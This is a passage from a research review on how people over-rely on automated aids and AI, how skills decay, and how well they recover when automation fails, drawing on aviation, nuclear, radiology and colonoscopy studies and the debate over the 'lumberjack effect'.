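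A later experiment tested how long such lessons last. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process plant. Depending on their group, the aid was fully reliable, sometimes gave wrong diagnoses or sometimes missed faults. A week later, they took a three-hour test in which the aid failed in both ways. The training had produced differences in trust, but these disappeared during the test. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, so preparing people for one kind of failure can leave them very vulnerable to another.

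Competence may matter more for checking a diagnosis than for noticing a fault. In the similar experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, everyone first passed a 45-minute test of manual fault-finding, and only about one person in five accepted a wrong diagnosis at a first failure. The test could have made the group more capable, either by excluding some people or by making everyone learn properly. But the two experiments also used different aids and different final faults, so the contrast is only weak evidence that manual training helps people judge advice.

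Feedback without a staged failure has had mixed results. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which telling people that they had succeeded or failed did not change how many faults they detected, though feedback about success made the work feel less effortful. But in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed many more hidden defects after seeing how their own solutions had performed. People may learn more from seeing the particular fault they missed than from being told only whether they succeeded or failed.

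### Pilots, controllers and radiologists

People with years of experience still show the problem, although often less strongly, so practice does not eventually solve it. In the manual-interval studies, experienced pilots found fewer faults with the aid on than by hand, but the drop was smaller than among non-pilots.

Air traffic controllers show a similar pattern. In experiments published in 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. The aid reduced their workload when it was reliable, a result that Singh, Singh and Saha cite in support of their own. When it was imperfect, the controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. They had plenty of practice at finding conflicts, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

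Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman suggested in 1993 that a trusting attitude towards automation leads to complacent behaviour only in combination with other conditions, which they listed as inexperience with the equipment, high workload, fatigue, and poor communication among the crew or with the ground. More practice with the equipment directly addresses only inexperience, and a total automation failure adds to the workload.

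Medicine provides the clearest comparison between people with different levels of experience. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
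|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the groups' accuracy differed by less than three points, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would hardly have seen the value of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but their accuracy was still about 37 points lower than with correct suggestions. Most of the benefit appeared only in the most experienced group, as the middle group was just five points ahead of the least experienced.

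These figures compare how the radiologists performed with good and bad advice, not how they would have done alone. If the suggestions had disappeared instead, the experienced readers' performance might have fallen much less. The study shows that expertise is worth preserving in case an aid goes wrong, but that it does not fully protect people from the aid's errors.

### Training people to catch AI errors

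Recent courses in using AI teach people to question what it produces. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, tested doctors who had taken one. Their 20-hour training covered the abilities of large language models, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. Forty-four of them diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with the usual medical resources. Half received error-free recommendations, and half received ones with deliberate errors in three cases.

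The doctors exposed to errors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If all the loss came from the three flawed cases, they lost about 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

In the trial, 20 hours of training was not enough to protect these doctors. The training may still have helped, but the trial could not measure its effect because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points or 30. Evaluating the course would require comparing trained and untrained doctors who saw the same errors.

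Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested nudges shown to doctors while they worked. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, then a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating for each case, with the ratings supplied by three other language models.

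Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Qazi and colleagues describe the traffic light as a way to direct attention selectively, which fits the arithmetic of looking and recognising, since a doctor has time to scrutinise only some recommendations. But the lights also gave the doctors new information, so a doctor could have scored higher by distrusting whatever carried a red light, without reasoning more carefully. The cues are also automated, so an outage that took down every language model would remove them along with the advice. Doctors who had come to depend on them might be no better prepared than before.

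Another approach is to teach people where an AI tends to go wrong. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) reports that this improved people's ability to anticipate a language model's failures in ten subjects and worsened it in four. This count alone is weak evidence of a general benefit, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time if each subject were equally likely to improve or worsen. The lessons may work for some kinds of question and mislead people about others. They also become outdated when a new model has different weaknesses.

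General knowledge about AI does not seem to be a good substitute. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found no correlation between computer science students' self-reported AI literacy and how they relied on an AI's answers. The study suggests that students may feel knowledgeable without being able to recognise an unreliable answer, and recommends teaching practical skills such as spotting invented facts. By contrast, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that an AI literacy course improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Using a model more selectively is useful, but it is a different skill from detecting the model's errors or doing the task without it.

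There is still fairly little evidence on how people learn while working with AI over time. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis, identified ten studies that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task. Most of the tasks involved classification or prediction, such as screening baggage X-rays or forecasting basketball games. Only one asked people to create something, in that case translated computer code. People who label images can be told after each one whether they were right, but such feedback may be hard to provide to programmers, who may not learn for months that an agent's code contained a defect.

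### Retraining after a total failure

No published experiment appears to have directly tested retraining after a total automation failure. Such an experiment would let people rely on an aid for a long time, switch it off permanently, retrain a randomly chosen half and compare how many faults each half found. The training studies of the past 25 years trained people beforehand and mostly measured how well they supervised an aid that was still running.

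The group without retraining would be essential, because people recover on their own. In the 1992–93 shutdown, detection rose within 20 minutes although nobody received instruction. If researchers had given everyone a refresher after the first ten minutes, they could easily have credited it with an improvement that was already under way. The group without retraining should also keep working while the others train, because finding faults is practice too.

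The experiment would need more people than most in this field have used. If individuals varied as much as they did in the experiment by Singh, Singh and Saha, about 31 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of 15 percentage points. With 12 per group, as in many of the early studies, the true benefit would have to be about 24 points to have the same chance of being detected. Results after a shutdown might vary somewhat less, because each person would have more faults to find, but an experiment with 24 people could still miss a worthwhile effect.

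Retraining would probably add least in settings like the laboratory, where a fault arrives every 40 seconds and the gauge confirms each correct response, because the work itself provides plenty of practice and feedback. In a plant with one fault a week, an operator would need more than seven months to encounter the 32 faults that participants faced in 20 minutes, and might never learn about the ones they missed. A simulator could present all 32 in an afternoon and show the operator each one they missed.

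## Loss of skill over months and years in cockpits and clinics, 2009 to 2026

A two-hour laboratory session is too short for people to lose an established skill, so the experiments on reliance and training provide little evidence of how years of automation affect a person's ability. Researchers have had to study those effects using accidents, tests of people who have worked with automation for most of their careers, and hospital records. This evidence is harder to interpret because researchers can rarely assign people at random to years of reliance, and they seldom know how well the same people performed before the automation arrived.

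### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the official French investigation, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The displayed speeds became wrong, and the autopilot and then the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode called alternate law, in which the computers no longer prevented a stall. (A wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle.)

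The captain was resting, so two copilots had to take over. They needed to keep the wings level with gentle movements, hold a suitable pitch and thrust, and follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The left-hand display showed the correct speed again after 29 seconds, and the right-hand display did so after about a minute at most.

Within 11 seconds, one copilot said "we've lost the speeds", but neither called for the procedure. The pilot flying made large control movements and raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed from about 35,000 to 38,000 feet while losing speed. When a continuous stall warning began, he applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. The warning lasted 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it, and the crew never recognised the stall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft hit the sea less than three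 minutes later.

The failure was only partly silent. The copilots received a warning that the autopilot had been lost, but no message identified the airspeed readings as the cause. They knew they had to fly by hand but did not correctly understand what was wrong.

The BEA found that the copilots of Air France Flight 447 had never trained in manual handling at high altitude, so they had no such skill to lose through years of flying on autopilot. They had practised responding to unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but only at lower altitudes. They had also practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning.

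The aircraft's design also made the situation harder to understand. Guidance bars on the displays disappeared and reappeared, and may have directed the pilot to raise the nose. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system rejected the wing-angle readings and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. BEA also cited the crew's surprise when the autopilot disconnected, poor coordination between the copilots and the captain's failure to name his deputy clearly. Crews in earlier incidents had also tended to dismiss similar stall warnings as false. The icing problem was already known, and Air France had fitted a different model of probe to the first of its aircraft two days before the accident.

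### Sixteen airline pilots without their automation

A simulator allows a more direct test of what experienced pilots can still do. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. The pilots had spent 73% of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along a planned route, and 89% in aircraft with a flight director, a display that shows how to move the controls.

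The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, although only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. As they approached the airport area, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases with the autopilot on, 11 of 48 by hand with the flight director, and 7 of 48 by hand without it. Casner and colleagues found no significant difference between these conditions. The pilots did worse in the busy minutes after abandoning a landing, when they missed 14 of 64 speed assignments by hand.

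Navigation without the computer went much worse. The pilots had to use radio beacons, check a paper chart and work out what came next. Fifteen of the 16 could tune a beacon, and 15 could fly to it, but many had trouble keeping track of the flight. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart, three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

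Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have alerted the pilots to them.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Left assigned altitude or heading, or approached a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
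| All airspeeds were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

The pilots noticed 47 of the 48 faults but had difficulty working out what was wrong in time to prevent the consequences, so the detection rate alone overstates how well they performed. All five pilots who did not check another altimeter left their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who checked one.

The airspeed fault resembled the one on Air France 447. Fifteen pilots let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. Fourteen responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, which the Air France pilot had not done, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots resolved the problem after no more than two stall warnings, while the others had between 4 and 13.

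Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors. The correlation among the 16 pilots was .56, with a 95% confidence interval of about .09 to .83. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots who stop following the computer's work lose the ability to do it themselves. However, pilots who tend to daydream might have paid less attention during the test without having lost any skill.

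The study also has no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown for years without automation. The decline in their skills is inferred from what they said about their training. All 16 remembered considerable practice with radio beacons, but none still practised with them. Three did not remember much training in puzzling instrument readings, so they may always have had trouble with the faults. The pilots' copilot had also been told not to point out problems, whereas a real colleague might have caught some of the errors.

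For most of the test, the automation was deliberately absent and the pilots knew what they had to do by hand. Only the fault alerts were lost without notice. The results therefore indicate what these pilots could do when prepared, and they would probably have done worse in an unexpected failure.

### Hand skills, thinking skills and refresher practice

An older experiment had found the same split between kinds of skill. As Casner and colleagues describe it, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying, stopped them flying altogether, and tested them again after four months. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of completed steps, picturing their position and recognising abnormal situations.

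One likely reason is that the aircraft gives pilots constant feedback on their hand movements. If the nose is too high, the instruments show it at once and the pilot can adjust. A forgotten step in a procedure may not show up until much later. Diagnosis is even harder, because the pilot has to remember which faults could produce the readings and which other instrument would distinguish between them.

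Automation also lets pilots practise some skills more than others. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the 2014 test flew with the autopilot off at least sometimes, but none navigated by beacon without the computer. The difference between their hand-flying and their navigation may therefore reflect unequal practice as well as different rates of forgetting. The 1971 experiment is better evidence about forgetting, because those pilots had stopped practising altogether.

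*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues that found the same pattern more widely, with faster decay in cognitive and accuracy-based tasks than in physical ones. But hand skills decay too. In a 2016 study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, Haslbeck and Hoermann found that recent practice predicted performance on a precise manual approach better than total flying experience did.

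No interval for refresher practice is well established. The 1971 result implies that four months without practice is too long for the thinking skills of instrument flight, but Boet and colleagues reported in 2011 that people retained a complex procedural skill for at least a year after a single realistic simulator session. How long a skill lasts depends on the task and on how well the person learned it, so no single interval suits every job.

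Regulators require pilots and reactor operators to use their skills at set intervals. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, and one who falls short must do 40 hours of supervised work before resuming. Reactor operators also practise specified abnormal events every year and take an annual operating test. Gan and Gan report that the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines in 2013 to include more manual flying. Three years later, a government auditor found that the regulator lacked a good way to know how often pilots flew by hand.

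Recent practice also has to cover the skills that a failure demands. One of the Air France copilots had flown the outward leg to Rio to keep his qualification current. That gave him a recent landing but no experience of hand-flying at 35,000 feet. In the 2014 test, pilots who sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training dealt with the faults no better than the others, perhaps because they had rehearsed only a few familiar ones. More frequent sessions might achieve little unless the faults also vary.

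### Colonoscopy in four Polish centres

In medicine, the most discussed evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

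Four Polish centres introduced the AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the system switched on or off automatically according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

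Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex, and it occurred at all four centres. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most.

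The five women among the 19 doctors accounted for much of the fall. Their adenoma detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which was not statistically significant. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients in the second period. The women account for about two-thirds of that shortfall, though they did only 27% of the examinations. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

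The adenoma detection rate also differs from the detection rates in the gauge experiments because nobody knows how many adenomas were there to find. The rate falls if doctors miss more adenomas or if fewer patients have any. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The added patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that adjustment for age and sex could not correct, and busier doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and they did not know the reason for the examination for 37% of patients.

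The examinations done with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, down from 28.4% before the AI arrived. An earlier trial found that the same system raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If it did so here, the rate in these patients would have been about 21% without it, close to the 22.4% on AI-free days. These figures would be expected if the AI worked normally and the later patients had fewer adenomas, but also if doctors had become less careful both with and without AI, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

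Even if doctors did miss more adenomas, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because their attention may have changed rather than their ability to recognise an adenoma. On average, each had done only about 39 examinations with AI in the period analysed, plus some of the earlier ones excluded from the analysis. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time. They use this to dismiss other changes over time as an explanation, but it also counts against rapid skill decay. They suggest instead that doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI, and they cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on.

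Reduced attention would also explain how a loss could appear within three months, and attention might recover faster than a lost skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), although the confidence interval includes a fall or rise of about half.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. The study does show that detection without AI was lower after AI was introduced, which is a good reason to investigate further. In October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* still listed the study as the only direct evidence of lost clinical skill its search had found.

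The AI's absence was planned, and doctors could see whether it was marking the screen, so nobody had to discover during an examination that it had stopped working.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

A larger study in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that needs no laboratory confirmation of the polyp type.

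| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's performance after the AI was removed differed significantly from its performance before. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, though, the confidence interval includes a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The intervals from the two studies overlap, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, and some found its sound signal disturbing. If they largely ignored the aid, removing it would have had little effect on them.

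Pedersen and colleagues suggested that timing explained the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any harm might have worn off. The Norwegian averages could easily hide a temporary loss, which would matter a good deal in a hospital facing a sudden outage. Each experienced doctor did about 174 examinations after the AI was removed. If their detection had been ten points lower for the first 20 and then returned to normal, their average would have fallen by only about one point.

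However, timing does not explain the result from Japan. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years. After matching similar patients, they analysed 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without. Doctors with high initial detection rates continued to improve in the examinations without AI, while those with low initial rates did not change significantly. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal.

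Doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, and that improvement could hide a small harm from AI. Pedersen and colleagues make this criticism of the Japanese study, but it also applies to the inexperienced doctors in their own study. Still, two larger studies did not find the decline seen in Poland. A large, lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors looks less likely than it did in 2025, though a small or brief one remains possible.

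### Skill that was never acquired

Someone who learns a job with AI from the start may never develop the skill to do it alone. This matters for recovery because a person who once had a skill can probably regain it faster than someone else can learn it for the first time. To show that people have lost a skill, researchers must know how well those people used to perform, whereas showing that people never acquired it requires a comparison group that learned the same task without AI.

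Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, describe an experiment in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice than those without it. When the AI was taken away for an exam, they did 17% worse than students who had never used it. Since the other students had learned the same material without AI, the AI users had probably learned less in the first place, and their good practice results had hidden this.

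Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested people learning to use a programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Gan and Gan report that AI assistance could affect how much participants learned, depending on how they used it. For instance, asking an AI to explain a function leaves more of the thinking to the learner than asking it for finished code. Gan and Gan rightly treat the experiment as evidence about how people form skills, since it did not track whether experienced programmers' skills deteriorated.

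An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warned that AI could become a crutch for medical trainees and hide a lack of skill until the AI was removed. The closest thing to a test of this warning comes from the inexperienced Norwegian doctors, who had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. They found more polyps with AI, and their detection did not fall below its starting level after the AI was removed.

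The seven doctors' average rate rose from 31.9% before AI to 36.3% afterwards, but almost all of the rise can be explained by a change in who did the examinations rather than by learning. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, so the others counted for more. If every doctor had kept their original rate, this change alone would have raised the average to 35.8%.

An average of about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and one might expect inexperienced doctors to improve in that time. Their lack of progress could mean that AI had slowed their learning, or that they had plateaued before the study began. Pedersen and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no group of similar doctors who worked without AI over the same period.

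## Whether more automation makes the return to manual work harder, 2012 to 2026

The AI systems in the colonoscopy studies marked suspected growths on a screen and left everything else to the doctor. Many aids do more, and some do nearly all of the work. Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for how much of the work, from gathering information to acting, an aid does in place of the person.

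An aid for avoiding mid-air collisions can show the pilot where the other aircraft is, recommend a climb, or make the aircraft climb by itself. Each option is more automated than the one before. The first also becomes more automated if the display shows only the most threatening aircraft instead of all nearby traffic. Wickens (2021) used a similar example in a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, to explain what he and his colleagues call the lumberjack effect. They compare automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is, and claim that more automation helps more in routine work and hurts more when it fails.

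Wickens gave several reasons to expect more automation to make the return to manual work harder. People look less at a process when an aid does more of the work. They also remember a situation less well if they did not choose the actions, and over a longer period they may lose the skill to act.

Part of the effect is arithmetic, however. Suppose people resolve 70% of conflicts on their own, 80% with a traffic display, and 95% with an aid that also recommends a manoeuvre. If both aids stop and everyone returns to 70%, one group drops by 10 points and the other by 25, although neither aid has harmed anyone's ability. To show that the more automated aid left people less able to cope, researchers have to compare how well the groups perform after the failure rather than the size of each group's drop.

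### Three aids for the same faults

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch made this comparison in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), with the simulated life-support system that the same laboratory used to study first failures. They trained 56 engineering students to diagnose and manage faults by hand, then divided them into four groups of 14. The first group got an aid that diagnosed each fault. The second group's aid also listed the actions to take, and the third group's carried out those actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The fourth group never had an aid.

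All four groups worked through five 40-minute blocks, each with six matched faults, and did block 1 by hand. Three groups then used their aids for two hours, and the researchers withdrew the aids for block 5. Block 5 therefore resembled a total automation failure, except that an alarm still announced every fault. The students had to diagnose the faults and keep the system stable, but they did not have to detect them.

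The table shows how the groups did while they had the aids. The last column covers an extra fault at the end of block 4, which all three aids misdiagnosed.

| What the aid did | Average time to identify a fault | Average time oxygen was out of range | Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 28.3 seconds | 142.5 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosed and recommended actions | 28.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 7 of 14 |
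| Diagnosed and carried out actions | 20.9 seconds | 103.1 seconds | 5 of 14 |

The most automated of the three aids helped students most in routine work. Some of the benefit came from students accepting its diagnoses sooner, since all three diagnosed faults equally well. When the aid misdiagnosed a fault, the degree of automation made no significant difference. All three aids did considerable harm in that case, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the fault correctly.

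After the researchers withdrew the aids, the three groups did not differ reliably in how many faults they diagnosed correctly, and on average they identified faults faster than in block 1. They differed only in how well they controlled the oxygen level. Students who had used either of the simpler aids controlled it considerably better than in block 1, while those who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse.

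Manzey and colleagues called this evidence weak. The difference became statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04) when they combined the two groups with simpler aids and compared them with the third group. They had also tested two other measures of the return to manual work and found no effect on either, so a single result at this level could be due to chance.

If the difference is real, it probably reflects missed practice more than lost skill. Each repair took a minute, during which students with the simpler aids had to keep the system stable by hand. They did this for at least 18 faults before block 5, while the most automated aid did it for the third group. All three groups kept practising diagnosis, because they had instructions to check the aid's suggestions and looked at about 93% of the readings they needed. The return to manual work was therefore harder only in keeping the system stable,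 which the third group had stopped doing.

Older experiments that Manzey and colleagues cite had partly similar results. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris found that people made planning decisions more slowly after losing a decision aid, and that those who had used one of the more automated versions slowed down most. But in a 2002 study by Lorenz and colleagues, people coped better with a complete failure if they had used an aid that acted by itself unless vetoed. That aid waited a fixed time for a veto, and people used the time to check its diagnosis. A more automated aid can therefore still leave people well informed if it gives them time to follow what it is doing.

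### A meta-analysis of 18 experiments

The main evidence for the lumberjack effect is a meta-analysis that Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published in 2014. They combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the aids within each experiment from least to most automated, and ranked performance with each aid from worst to best. Aids that did not differ significantly on a measure shared a rank.

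The researchers then calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, for each experiment and averaged the values. Tau is +1 if performance always improves with more automation and −1 if it always gets worse.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

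All three averages differed significantly from zero and fit the lumberjack effect. The breakdown result is the most relevant to a total failure, because Onnasch and colleagues defined breakdown performance as how well people did the task when they had to take it back after the automation had stopped completely. They counted mistakes such as overlooking a fault that the aid had missed, or following its wrong advice, as signs of poor situation awareness.

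The correlations measure how consistently the rankings agree, not how much performance changes. With three aids there are three pairs to compare. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the two simpler aids tied, and the most automated one ranked below each of them after the aids were gone. That gives two pairs in which more automation went with worse performance, none in which it went with better, and one tie. With the standard correction for ties, the correlation is

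τ = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) ≈ −0.82.

This apparently very strong effect comes from the difference in oxygen control that Manzey and colleagues had called weak. The result would be the same whether the oxygen had stayed out of range ten seconds or ten minutes longer, as long as the difference was significant. The method can also understate an effect, because a large but non-significant difference in a small experiment counts as a tie.

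The average correlation of −0.34 is also somewhat uncertain. The correlation was negative in five of the nine experiments, about zero in three, and positive in one. The published p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-tailed test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test gives about 0.06.

Onnasch and colleagues also suggested a critical boundary between aids that help people understand a situation and aids that help them decide what to do. For the six experiments that compared aids on both sides of it, they reported an average correlation of −0.90 between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown. But their table of individual results shows that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. One was the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, and the other was a sleep-loss experiment by the same laboratory with the same life-support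 simulation.

Without those two, the other seven average about −0.17, which does not differ reliably from zero. This is a harsh test, because it removes two of the three most negative results. Still, at least for total failures, the advice to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions rests on much less evidence than "a meta-analysis of 18 experiments" suggests.

### Nuclear crews in a realistic simulator

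The meta-analysis also drew mostly on students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used other participants, and that in one of these, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Across these four experiments and one of their own, more automation was associated with better routine performance in one, worse performance in another, and no difference in three. They concluded that there was little evidence for the trade-off in complex work, and had lingering doubts about whether the ranking method could support it at all.

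The table is weaker evidence about what happens when automation fails. Only one of the five experiments, a study of air traffic controllers, included a result for the return to manual work, and that correlation was zero. The table therefore mainly shows that researchers had rarely tested experts.

Jamieson and Skraaning also questioned whether automation in real workplaces can be measured on a single scale. They quoted a report on flight-deck automation which found that several airlines had tried to teach pilots a fixed hierarchy of levels and then abandoned it. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the flight director and the automatic thrust control separately, in combinations that do not fit on one scale. This would also make the effect of a failure hard to predict, because a pilot who has lost only automatic thrust has a different job from one who has lost only guidance.

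Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported their own experiment in full in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, either by hand or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Their workload and handling of failures did not change reliably.

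Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the procedure system had never failed. A valve in the plant had failed to close, but the crews still had a working aid. Such an aid may well help people deal with a broken valve, and a more automated one may help more. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails.

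Wickens and colleagues also doubted the measure of situation awareness. It asked operators how important various plant readings were, which partly tests general knowledge of the plant. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Wickens and colleagues added that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, since crews reported more problems with being out of touch with the process when the automation did more.

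They also suspected that eight crews were too few to reveal a difference. Each crew worked in every condition, which makes an experiment more sensitive. But with eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average difference is more than one standard deviation of that difference across crews. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a moderate effect.

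In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and continued to warn designers that there was no good evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work. That is a fair reading of the evidence up to then, but it does not show that the effect is absent.

The disagreement about the valve is partly about definitions. Under Skraaning and Jamieson's 2024 taxonomy, a failed component that automation depends on can count as an automation failure. The experiment is therefore relevant to how crews cope with the full range of problems in an automated plant. But it provides little evidence about total automation failure, because no crew had to work without the procedure system after coming to rely on it.

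### An autopilot with the wrong coordinates

In his talk, Wickens described two further experiments in which the aid failed, though it gave wrong guidance instead of stopping. In one, people used three camera views to steer a simulated robotic arm past obstacles, a simplified version of a task that astronauts train for. They steered by hand without guidance, by hand with a line showing the right path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. They had several hours of practice and then six trials with correct guidance. On the seventh trial, the coordinates were wrong and the line led into a table. The warning of nearby hazards also failed on that trial.

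The autopilot gave the best performance when the coordinates were right and the worst when they were wrong. The line alone gave some of the benefit and reduced performance very little when the coordinates were wrong. The lumberjack effect predicts this pattern. The comparison is fairer than many because everyone faced the same wrong coordinates.

But the autopilot was still moving the arm. It could drive the arm into the table while the operator looked away for a moment, whereas an operator following the line had to steer the arm there. If the autopilot had stopped, the arm would presumably have stayed where it was, and the operator would have had time to look at the cameras. More automation can therefore make a malfunction more dangerous without making manual work harder after the automation stops.

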